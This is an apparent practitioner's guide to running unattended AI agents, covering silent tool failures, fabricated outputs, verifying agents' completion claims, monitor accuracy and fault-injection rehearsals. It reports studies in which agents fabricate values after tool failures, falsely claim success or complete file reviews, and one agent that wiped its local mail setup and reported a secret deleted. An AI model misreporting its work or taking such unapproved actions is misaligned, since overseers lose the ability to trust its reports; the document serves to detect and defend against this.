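LiteLLM's *Incident Report* describes a milder case, lasting about 20 minutes, in software that connects programs to many providers' models. LiteLLM calculates what each call cost from a price list it downloads from GitHub. If the download failed, it switched to an older copy without logging a warning. Calls to models missing from that copy still worked, but their recorded cost was zero. Zero is also the correct cost of a free model, so nobody could have detected the fault from the recorded cost alone.

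### How a quota error became a bare "502"

When the evening digest failed two days in a row, each program that passed the error along left out a little of the information it had received, until the cause was lost.

| Program | What it received | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback provider | A request beyond its free quota | An error that explained the quota had run out |
| Adapter, which chooses the provider | The full explanation | A general 502 error with the explanation in its body |
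| Proxy | The 502 error and its body | The error's short text, without the body |
| Digest job | The short text | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

If an error message had named both the main provider's outage and the exhausted quota, Wu could have worked out whether to wait or pay for more quota. The documentation for OpenClaw, the framework Wu's system runs on, describes such an error. When every candidate model has failed, the error gives details of each attempt and, if known, the earliest time a provider can be tried again.

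In an agent system, an error message often goes into a model's prompt. The model may treat a message like "502" as material to write about, whereas a person would at least recognize that something broke.

### How a malformed character became a platform crisis

Wu's system ran a nightly job that looked for common themes in about 290 notes. One night it sent Wu an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The crisis had not happened. Six steps led to the false analysis.

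1. A note copied from the web contained a stray surrogate, which is half of a two-part character code and is invalid by itself.
2. The program writing the request to the model crashed on this character and left the request cut off in the middle.
3. The adapter rejected the damaged request with error 400.
4. A logging function printed the error to standard output, the channel a program uses for its results.
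5. The calling script captured everything on that channel and saved it as the model's findings. The cache filled with the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
6. A second model call, meant to combine the findings, looked for a theme in the error messages and wrote about trouble at a platform. The system delivered this as an ordinary daily insight.

Command-line programs have a second output channel, standard error, for messages about the run itself. A shell script that captures a command's output normally captures only standard output. Wu added `>&2` to the logging function to send its messages to standard error instead. With that change, the script at the fifth link would have captured no error text, so the model at the sixth would have had none to present as a crisis.

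The redirection is a better fix than cleaning up the character, although Wu did both. A timeout or an expired password would also have passed from the log to the cache. Wu argues that a few design flaws spread an endless number of such triggers.

But the redirection doesn't recover the lost findings. The cache now has a gap, and if the script treats the gap as "no themes in these notes", the analysis will be incomplete without anyone knowing, so the script also has to check whether the model call succeeded.

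Fabrication can also start from true information. Another of Wu's digests received a list of the day's relevant research papers and announced a new version of Wu's own project, which the system had wrongly inferred from the list. In a third case, the system saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. Wu now removes alerts from the chat history before a model reads it and labels the source of each piece of added information.

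### Models usually report a failure they are told about

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how much the form of a tool error affects whether a model answers honestly. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, and always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false reason for not answering.

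When the tool returned an explicit error or a timeout, none of the answers were dishonest under the researchers' standard prompt. When the tool reported success but returned no usable value, the share of dishonest answers was 8.1% for an empty result, 23.3% for corrupted text and 45.3% for a value replaced by "[REDACTED]". The study also counts repeating the unusable text as fabrication, so some of these answers probably wouldn't have fooled a person.

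The researchers then required the model to begin each answer with a line reading `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. Across all kinds of failure, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A script can also read this line, and it should treat a missing line as a failure, because almost half of the answers without one contained fabrications.

The tools never returned a good value, so the experiment can't show how often the extra instruction makes a model reject a good value. It also relied mainly on one model, with a related model as judge. But the instruction is easy to add, and none of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included guidance for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

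### Silent faults in 15 real APIs

A status line helps when the model can detect that a response is unusable, but it does little when the response contains a believable wrong number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* calls this a silent API failure. The response reports success, but because of an underlying silent fault, its content doesn't answer the request.

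The researchers looked for three kinds of silent fault in 15 public APIs used in research.

| Mistake in the request | What the API did silently | APIs affected |
|---|---|---|
| A filter with a slightly wrong name | Ignored the filter and counted everything | 10 of 15 |
| A typo in a filter's value, such as a bad date | Ignored the filter | 3 of the 14 tested |
| More records per page than the API allows | Returned fewer records | 6 of the 14 tested |

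Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these faults. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 records when the right answer was 4,225.

Li, Guo and colleagues found the same behaviour in commercial APIs. In a search for people by employer size, one API expected a range written as "51,200". When given "51-200", it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. A long list of real people probably won't make a careful reader suspicious the way an empty result might.

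To measure the effect on agents, the silent-failure study built a catalogue of 400 records and asked seven openly available models to count those that met two or three conditions. With a silent fault in the catalogue and no protection, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. The rate was 89.8% in tests on nine of the real APIs, where the documentation got one filter name slightly wrong.

### Why a warning is not enough

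The obvious remedy is to have a second model review each response. The researchers tested four versions of this reviewer. It saw either just the request and response or also the results of extra test queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an order that the runtime enforced by withholding the count.

| What the reviewing model saw | Wrong answers when it advised | Wrong answers when the runtime blocked |
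|---|---|---|
| The request and response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The test queries as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Without the extra queries, the reviewer had little evidence to judge a count by, since wrong counts look much like right ones. With the queries, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of those flagged runs. In a separate test, agents reported the count in 64.4% of the runs where they received an automatic warning, even though their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on runs without a fault to 0.43.

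One likely reason is that the task asked for a number and offered no alternative. When the researchers added a prompt allowing "cannot be determined" as an answer, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. With the same prompt but no warning, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

This doesn't quite isolate the effect of permission to abstain, because the added prompt also explained that an API can report success and return wrong data. The share of wrong answers also varied by model, from zero to 59%. Among newer models given both the warning and the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 2.3% wrong answers, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave 45.1%. A company that relies on permission to abstain has to test it on its own model, and again whenever it changes models.

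### How SilentGuard checks a response

With SilentGuard, the researchers' own guard, the model no longer makes the decision. For example, the company's agent might query its bug tracker for the number of open reports labeled "P1".

1. Before sending the request, the runtime compares its parameters with the list the API publishes. If the agent wrote `lable` instead of `label`, the runtime rejects the request and returns the permitted names.
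2. After the response arrives, the runtime sends extra queries to check the count. Open reports with the label and open reports without it must add up to all open reports. If the tracker has 40 open reports and eight are P1, then 8 + 32 = 40 and the count passes. If the tracker ignores the label, each query returns 40, and 40 + 40 is not 40.
3. The runtime repeats this for every condition in the query, with two extra queries each. In general, where *F* is the set of conditions, *C* is the one under test and *N* is the number of matching records, *N*(*F*) + *N*(*F* with *C* reversed) = *N*(*F* without *C*).
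4. If the check fails, the runtime sends the original request again, in case the fault was temporary. It releases the new result only if that passes.
5. If the second result also fails, the runtime removes the count and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count can't be determined.
6. The runtime accepts only a final answer that matches a checked count. It rejects any other count twice, then gives the answer "cannot be determined" itself.

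For lists, the runtime checks that every record meets the conditions and that none appears twice. Where no exact rule exists, it uses patterns learned from earlier good responses, such as a price always being positive. These patterns can raise false alarms, so a response that breaks one normally triggers only a warning.

Removing the failed count reduced wrong answers. In a version that accepted only counts that passed the check but left failed counts visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, compared with 1.7% for SilentGuard. Agents in that version often tried other queries until one passed, then reported its count.

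SilentGuard would not have caught the mistake on the third night. The tracker had no label called "urgent", so the count was zero and the totals still matched (0 + 40 = 40). The tracker had correctly applied the wrong filter. Li, Guo and colleagues address this problem by listing the permitted values in the tool's machine-readable description. For one filter whose values the API had only indicated indirectly, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Their evidence comes through a commercial platform they are affiliated with, but it is easy to see why the change would help. If the tool's description listed "P1" to "P4", the agent would probably choose one of them, and the runtime could reject "urgent" before the search.

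### What the guard costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer at all. On the catalogue's faulty runs, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. On runs without a fault, accuracy stayed at 84.9%.

The researchers combined these results to estimate what happens when a quarter of runs have a fault. With SilentGuard, agents answer 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Without a guard, they answer 90%, and 24.6% are wrong. Out of 100 tasks, that is roughly 65 right answers and two wrong ones with the guard, compared with 68 right and 22 wrong without it. Losing three right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones is worthwhile for almost any unattended run, because nobody is there to separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

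Each faulty run took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens. For an agent with eight hours to work, this hardly matters unless the API charges for each query.

The 3.3% figure applies only to kinds of fault the check can detect. The researchers later wrote six new kinds and ran the guard on them without a model. It reduced wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors came from faults that kept the sums consistent. The check can also misfire when records have missing values or when the total changes between queries, as it might in a busy bug tracker.

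On the real APIs, nearly all the benefit came from the first step, comparing parameter names with the published list. This check alone reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 70.8%. The agent learned which name was wrong and could often fix its request. The company should start with this check, since it needs no extra queries.

### A procedure for the overnight agent

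**Scripts should keep diagnostics out of the data.** Every script the agent uses should print results to standard output and everything else to standard error. The company can test this by making a tool fail on purpose and checking what the next program receives. Error text where findings belong can lead to fabricated results. For the same reason, the company should send alerts separately from the agent's conversation.

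A program that wraps an error should add its own explanation and keep the one it received, so that the original cause reaches the final message. That message is adequate if the person who gets it can tell what to do next.

An empty list can mean that a tool found nothing or that it wasn't allowed to look, as in Wu's 60-day backup failure. To distinguish such cases, the runtime can return one of five statuses with every result.

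| Status | When the runtime returns it | What the agent may report |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The search worked and matched something | The matching reports |
| Empty | The search worked and matched nothing | No matching reports |
| Refused | The tool lacked permission | It could not look, and which permission it lacked |
| Failed | The call returned an error or timed out | It could not look, and the original error |
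| Unverified | The response failed a check | The answer cannot be determined |

This turns many unsignalled failures into signalled ones. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, the model reported signalled failures honestly. They suggest converting failures this way but did not test it.

**The agent should be able to say that it doesn't know.** Its instructions should name "cannot be determined" as an acceptable answer, and the summary should have a place for it. Scoring must not treat that answer as worse than a wrong number, or it will reward guessing. Where an exact check exists, the runtime should enforce the result.

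**Developers should decide in advance which failures stop the run.** The developers of the agent that stored 614 unread memories had treated memory as optional, although the product depended on it. When deciding whether losing a dependency should stop the run, it helps to ask whether someone could mistake work done without it for work done with it.

| Dependency | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|
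| Bug tracker | Stop and alert someone, because the agent can't know what needs fixing |
| Test server | Keep the patches, but don't count any as fixed |
| Search for technical documentation | Continue, and list the failure in the summary |
| Cost tracking | Continue, but record the cost as unknown instead of zero |

Before stopping, the runtime can retry a call that only reads data, since many faults are brief. It shouldn't automatically retry a call that changes something. In the silent-failure study, sending every call twice helped agents recover from temporary faults more often, but it also led them to repeat bookings, payments or messages more than twice per run.

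## Checking an agent's claim that it has finished

The reliable way to check whether an agent has finished is to compare the state of the system after the run with what the task required. On the fourth morning in the example, the summary listed nine fixes, but the code repository contained six. A short script that counted the fixes in the repository would have caught the false claim before anyone read the summary.

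### One refund, three records

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent to cancel a $240 booking and refund the card used to pay for it. Half an hour later, the airline has three records of what happened.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| The agent's claim, 10:04 | Booking cancelled, $240 refund processed |
| The tool log, 10:03 | Cancellation: success. Refund R-118 for $240: accepted, status pending |
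| The payment database, 10:30 | R-118 failed at 10:11 because the card was closed. Amount refunded: $0 |

The payment system accepted the request before it tried the card, so only the database shows that the refund failed. The airline can check such claims in four steps.

1. Write down the required end state without the agent's help. Here it is a cancelled booking and exactly one completed refund of $240 to the original card.
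2. Save the relevant records before the run, so that an older refund can't pass for the new one.
3. After the run, wait for pending operations to finish and read the records again, using a script the agent can't edit. At 10:05 the refund was still pending, so a check then would have settled nothing.
4. Compare the records with the required state. A missing refund fails the check, and so does a second one, which an agent might issue by retrying after a timeout.

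*Silent Success*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends storing the agent's claim and the tool's reported result separately and alerting someone when they differ. This is sensible, though the post offers no measurements. It would have worked here, because "pending" differs from "processed", but it wouldn't catch a tool that reports success too early.

### Reading the right state

A check can also confirm a false claim if it looks in the wrong place. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website. Because the reset had happened, a check of the tool log or Ash's machine could have confirmed the claim. The study found several cases in which an agent's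 report contradicted the system's state, but it didn't try to measure how common they are.

In software work, a check can test the wrong version. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The summary on the fourth morning had the same flaw because the last test ran before the final change. The company can catch this by comparing the version in the test server's log with the version in the main code.

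An agent that resumes from a misleading record may also report work that was never needed or never happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took over an unchanged copy of the code with a nearly completed task list. It ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete without modifying anything. The guide recommends recording each attempt's starting version, commands, test results and final version. In this case, that record would have shown identical starting and final versions.

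Even when each action is checked, the whole task needs its own check, because a robot can carry out every movement correctly and still leave a cup in the wrong place. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents control robots, telling the agent which actions had failed reduced the share of failed episodes in which it claimed to have finished only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

### When the work leaves no record

Some tasks don't change any stored data. If an agent has to review 40 files, the files look the same afterwards whether or not it opened them. In such cases, the best record of what the agent did is the runtime's log of what the tools returned.

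In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used such logs to check twelve recent models. They gave each model sets of files small enough to read in full, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent skipped at least one file. In 622 of those 774 runs (80.4%), the agent's report was misleading, either because it explicitly claimed a complete review (409) or because it didn't mention the gap (213). Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

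If neither the system nor the log shows whether the agent finished a task, the company may be able to find evidence elsewhere. A mail server's log shows whether an email left, and a customer can say whether a repair worked. If no evidence is available, the morning summary should list the task as unverified and leave it out of the count of finished tasks.

### How often agents claim success falsely

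*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the most detailed study of false success. It covers 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. A run succeeds only if the final state matches what the task required. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by whether the agent's closing message claimed success or admitted failure.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
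|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 (36%) | 753 (44%) | 361 (21%) |

The 616 false successes are about 6% of all runs. The share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model's written reasoning often included arguments that an action should have worked, without a check of whether it had.

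In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state independently, which may explain why false success was rare there. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one such domain, with just 15 false successes.

Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. False successes made up 75.8% of the failures in which the agent recorded an explicit status. This figure is mainly of historical interest, since the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. It also excludes 1,042 runs in which the two types of agent in the sample stopped without recording a status. Counting them all as failures would reduce the share to 49% (1,425 of 2,921).

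Newer models still make false claims about their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. A report can misdescribe a detail of a task that the agent did finish, so this figure is not the rate at which agents falsely claim to have finished.

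An agent's admission of failure seems much more reliable than its claim of success. In one part of *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests the company should focus its checks on claims of success.

### Why language-model judges did poorly

Many operators monitor an agent with a second model, called a judge, that reads the record of each run and classifies it as a success or failure. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five prompts on tau2-bench.

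The study measures the monitors' ranking skill by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.64. Giving the judge the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's wording. Three of them rated runs that ended with a confident message 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the real outcome. When Advani tested whether the judges could tell false successes from honest failures, they were more suspicious of the agents that admitted failure, with an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.30 (0.5 is chance).

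Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, but that test can't show whether judges detect failure. It compared false successes with honest failures, so every run had failed. A judge that correctly marked them all as incomplete with equal confidence would have scored 0.5.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, got a similarly poor result on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Their judge, a Mistral model, labeled 99% of runs as failures, with an AUROC of 0.433. They point out that success on this benchmark depends on the final state of the database. Some tasks require no change to it, so a successful run can end in the same hand-off to a human as a failed one, and the judge can't distinguish them from the conversation alone.

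More recent judges have done better when they had evidence and a narrower question. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions and tool results. On 419 real reports, it had an average F1 score of 93.06% across faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Part of the improvement over Advani's judges probably comes from the stronger model. However, the detector checks whether the records support a claim, and those records can be misleading, as they could have been in Ash's case.

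In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge saw only the final camera images that the agent had already received. It recognized 70.2% of the false completion claims by robots running Claude Code and 80.9% of those by robots running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These rates don't show how many true claims the judge would reject.

### A simple classifier, and how far to trust it

Advani got better results from simple text classifiers. These weight each word and pair of words in a run by how often it appears there and how rare it is in other runs, then learn from labelled examples which ones predict a false success. They scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench when no task appeared in both the training and test data. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

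The comparison favours the classifiers because they were trained on labelled runs from the same domains, while the judges were given no examples. It is therefore stronger evidence for the value of same-domain examples than for the limits of language models.

There is also a risk that the classifiers simply learned how Advani had labelled the data. A failed run counted as a false success only if its closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been", and a classifier can learn to look for those phrases. Advani offers three tests against this objection:

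- Hiding the 30 most useful terms reduced the AUROC by only 0.001. But those terms accounted for just 22% of the classifier's total feature importance, so plenty of similar phrases may have remained.
- A classifier that never saw the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that saw only that message. This is stronger evidence, although the classifier may have learned to recognize tasks that agents often fail.
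- On AppWorld, the labels came from a database field and the classifier read only the sequence of API calls, so wording played no part. It scored 0.95. But every run in this test had failed too, so the classifier only separated agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which their status field already showed.

The classifier on tau2-bench probably detects something beyond the wording of the labels, but 0.83 may overstate how much.

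The classifiers also transfer poorly to new domains. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83 but made a more complex one worse. A classifier trained on runs by 2024 models scored 0.73 or less on runs by newer models, so an operator would need to retrain the classifier when the agent's model changes.

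Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. With 10% of runs flagged, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. However, the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect monitor that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes, so the ratio overstates how badly the judge did, though it still did badly.

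### Comparing a monitor with a rule that reads nothing

A high score may also come from a pattern in the data rather than from analysis of the run. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on tools that name the step at which a run went wrong. In three groups of tau-bench runs, a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. It beat every other method they tried on those groups, including a GPT-4o judge.

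The rule works because most of these failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up and hands the task back. No single action ruins such a run, so by convention the label marks where the agent gave up, usually at the end.

The researchers replayed the runs against a fresh copy of the database to find the earliest point after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a turning point. On failures of this kind, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

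Simple rules also do fairly well at detecting failed runs. Counting the steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, while the best single signal in the main test reached 0.787. That signal measures how far the model's activations differ from those in successful runs, so it requires access to the model's internals. These runs contain few false successes, so the figures can't be compared directly with Advani's. Still, anyone who buys or builds a monitor should ask how much better it detects failures than a step count does.

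### Why most flagged runs are sound

Even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when false success is rare. Suppose 5% of runs are false successes, and the monitor detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of the other runs. In 1,000 runs:

- 50 are false successes, and the monitor flags 40 of them.
- 950 are not, and the monitor flags 95 of them.

It flags 135 runs, of which 40, or about 30%, are real false successes. In general, if *p* is the share of false successes, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged runs that are real is

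precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 1% of runs are false successes, precision falls to about 7%. Naagarajan and Streif's detector finds 63% of failures at a 10% false alarm rate. They calculate that its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

The monitor is still useful for deciding which runs a person should check. Checking the 135 runs it flagged would find 40 false successes, compared with about seven in 135 runs chosen at random. But the other ten false successes are among the 865 runs it didn't flag, so an unflagged run still has about a 1.2% chance of being a false success.

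A stricter threshold can make the alerts more reliable, but the monitor would miss more false successes. If it detected only 60% of them but flagged just 2% of other runs, 30 of the 49 flagged runs would be false successes. The company should choose the threshold based on how many flagged runs its staff can check properly. The company shouldn't let the monitor reverse work automatically, because at the original settings that would undo 95 sound runs for every 40 false successes.

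### Dividing the work

Scripts should check every claim for which a record exists, since they can compare records exactly no matter how many checks they run. Models and people can then focus on claims that require interpretation.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Nine bugs are fixed | A script counts the fixes in the main code that passed the tests in their final version |
| The agent read all 40 files | A script compares the file list with the tool log |
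| The fix solves the customer's problem | A model compares the bug report with the change and cites its evidence, and a person reviews doubtful cases |
| The advice to a customer was correct | A classifier or a model ranks the conversations, and a person reads the most suspicious ones |

A single check can also combine a script and a model. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, a script determined which files the agent had read. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged only whether the report disclosed that some files were unread or claimed complete coverage.

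An agent can reach the correct end state without following the rules. Advani cites research in which 27% to 78% of successful benchmark runs contained procedural violations, such as a skipped policy check. So if a refund requires an identity check, the airline should also confirm from the tool log that the check took place.

The software company is probably too small to train a classifier. If its agent claims nine fixes a night and 5% of the claims are false, collecting 50 examples of false success would take about 110 nights, and someone would have to verify every claim to find them. The company would do better to write checks against the code repository and the test server. A large support operation with thousands of conversations a day could collect as many examples within days.

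Someone should also check a random sample of the claims that passed, because a monitor can't report the false claims it missed. If all 60 claims in a sample prove true, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such claims are false, since at a 5% rate the chance of that result would be only 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Checking two claims a night, this takes a month. The reviewer has to open the code or the payment record, not just reread the summary.

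## Rehearsing unattended runs and watching live ones

Before relying on the agent, the company can test its deadlines, approval rules and completion checks together by running the agent for a full night on the real machine while someone causes failures on purpose. Unlike a test suite, this rehearsal tests the staff as well as the software, because it mainly shows whether anyone learned of each failure in time to act.

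### A rehearsal in order

1. Run the agent under the account, schedule and permissions it will have in operation. Let the scheduler start it, because a run that a developer starts by hand can pick up her logins and saved permissions.
2. Leave the keyboard. Until morning, nobody opens the terminal or restarts anything unless an alert prompts them to.
3. Withhold every approval once. Make the agent attempt each kind of action that needs a person's permission, let the request expire, and check that the runtime follows the company's policy for unanswered requests.
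4. Cut each dependency in turn, including the bug tracker, the test server, the model provider and the channel that carries alerts. Restore each one before cutting the next.
5. For every fault, record when it began, who found out, and how soon.

The record of one night might look like this:

| Fault | Began | Who found out | Silence span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval withheld | 23:40 | The developer on call, by phone | 10 minutes |
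| Bug tracker offline | 00:30 | Staff reading the summary at 07:00 | 6.5 hours |
| Alert channel offline | 02:00 | The developer on call, through a second channel | 15 minutes |
| Test server returns an old result | 03:00 | Nobody | Still silent at 07:00 |

The agent may have handled the tracker outage sensibly, but the company still lost most of a night before anyone knew.

Dependencies can also fail without going offline. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) The program can return an error, delay a response, never respond, or alter a correct result. To choose a realistic mix, the researchers classified problem reports from 1,774 public tool projects. About 71% of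 the failures were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results without an error, and 10% were delays or missing responses. These are shares of problems reported on GitHub, where lasting faults are easier to report than brief ones.

The researchers then ran 25 tasks on three agent frameworks and two open models. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. A rehearsal that recorded only whether the agent finished would have missed most of the damage. The larger model handled the faults no better than the smaller one, but both are modest by current standards, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

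No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs meant to include one, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Anyone rehearsing should check that the fault happened before crediting the agent with surviving it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that makes this easy by marking each injected fault in the run's record.

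### How long to rehearse

Waiting for rare faults to occur takes too long. If a fault occurs on average once every 200 operating hours, it takes 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour nights, to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Injecting the same fault takes minutes. Testing six dependencies with four kinds of fault each requires 24 trials, which fit into two nights at half an hour per trial.

Fault injection has a good record in older systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Legolas, a 2024 tool that found 20 previously unknown bugs in six mature distributed systems. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists several newer tools for agents, including one that alters the model provider's responses.

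One trial per fault is enough for a fixed script, but a model may handle the same fault well one night and badly the next. If an agent mishandles a fault 20% of the time, a single trial has an 80% chance of missing the problem. It takes 14 trials to bring that chance below 5% (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044). The company can run repeated trials only for faults where a bad response would be expensive, such as a payment service that times out after accepting a payment.

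Cutting one dependency at a time also misses failures that occur only when two things go wrong together. Wu's evening digest failed only when the main provider was down and the fallback's quota had run out. Six dependencies make 15 pairs, but the pairs most worth testing are those in which one dependency backs up the other.

Fault injection can't fully replace long runs, because it covers only faults that somebody thought of. At least one rehearsal should run overnight and another over a weekend, so that logins have time to expire and logs to fill the disk.

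### Sabotage tests and the 67 empty checks

A sabotage test applies the same idea to the monitoring. Someone deliberately causes the exact failure a check should catch, then confirms that the check fires.

Wu recognized the need for this after finding that 67 governance checks, about 8% of the total, had passed for months without checking anything. Each check was an entry in a configuration file. The program that ran the checks read the code from one field, but these 67 had their code in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran empty code, which caused no error, and recorded a pass.

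Wu found the problem after adding a new check and deliberately introducing the violation it was meant to catch. The check still passed. The audit report couldn't have revealed the problem, because a working check also records a pass when it finds no violation.

Other sabotage tests exposed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own source. These checks would have passed even if the phrase had disappeared everywhere else.

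The company could test its check on the morning summary in four steps:

1. Add a claim to the summary that bug 212 is fixed, when it isn't.
2. Let the check run on its usual schedule.
3. Confirm that the alert reaches the phone of the person who should get it.
4. Remove the false claim and confirm that the check passes again.

The last step catches a check that always fails, which would otherwise appear to work perfectly. The third step is easy to skip, but Renze's repaired alert did not arrive the first time somebody tested it.

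Wu also ran a broader exercise with 16 ways of damaging the system, ten from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The system missed some of them at first, and the exercise was useful because it exposed those gaps. After Wu added checks for them, the system caught all 16. That score is only weak evidence of how well the system would catch damage that nobody thought to include.

### Deadlines, missing messages and known tasks

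A rehearsal shows how the system behaves on one night. After that, someone may rename a label in the tracker or install an update, so the live runs need monitoring too.

A watchdog with a deadline is the simplest part. For scheduled jobs, *Alerting*, a guide from the open-source monitoring project Prometheus, recommends alerting someone when a job has gone without a success for long enough to fit at least two full runs. It suggests ten hours for a job that starts every four hours and takes one hour. The next two runs should finish within eight hours of the last success, which leaves two hours of slack.

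A limit in hours works badly for an agent that runs only on weeknights. Two failed nights in a row show up 48 hours after the last success, so the company might set the limit at 50 hours. But a successful Friday run ends at 7 a.m. on Saturday, and the next one isn't due to finish until Tuesday, so the alarm would go off every Monday at 9 a.m. Counting missed runs instead of hours avoids these false alarms.

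Two nights is also a lot of work to lose. Prometheus advises running a job more often if its owner can't tolerate a single failure. If each bug gets its own run, as suggested earlier for handling refusals, the watchdog can raise an alert after a few failed bugs instead of two failed nights.

The watchdog can stop too, so the company also needs an alarm that goes off when an expected message doesn't arrive. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes the usual arrangement, in which the company's monitoring system sends a test alert to an outside service every few minutes. If the test alerts stop, the service contacts someone. This works even when the whole office loses power, because the service needs nothing from the company to detect that the alerts have stopped.

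For the overnight agent, the script that counts verified fixes could message the outside service each morning, and the service could raise an alert if no message arrives by 07:15. The script must send the message only after finishing the count, because a message sent on a timer would arrive even if the count had failed.

These alarms don't show whether the agent can do its job. To test that, the company can send a small task with a known answer through the whole system, from the bug tracker to the summary. Each night it could plant a trivial bug in a practice repository and have a script check at 00:30 that the agent has fixed it. If the fix needs approval from the developer on call, who has agreed to give it, the task also tests the approval channel.

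The task should be small. At 2.4 minutes per action, a five-action task takes 12 minutes, or 2.5% of an eight-hour night. The script should exclude the planted fix from the nightly count so that a night with no real work doesn't look productive. If the agent fails the task, that is a clear reason to wake somebody, though a pass is only weak evidence that it can handle harder work.

### Detectors for loops and stalled plans

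An agent can also waste a night repeating itself. Many runtimes now check for this, mostly by applying fixed rules to the record of tool calls. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a rule-based detector that makes no model calls and so costs almost nothing to run. When the detector finds a repeated failure, the runtime prompts the model to try something else.

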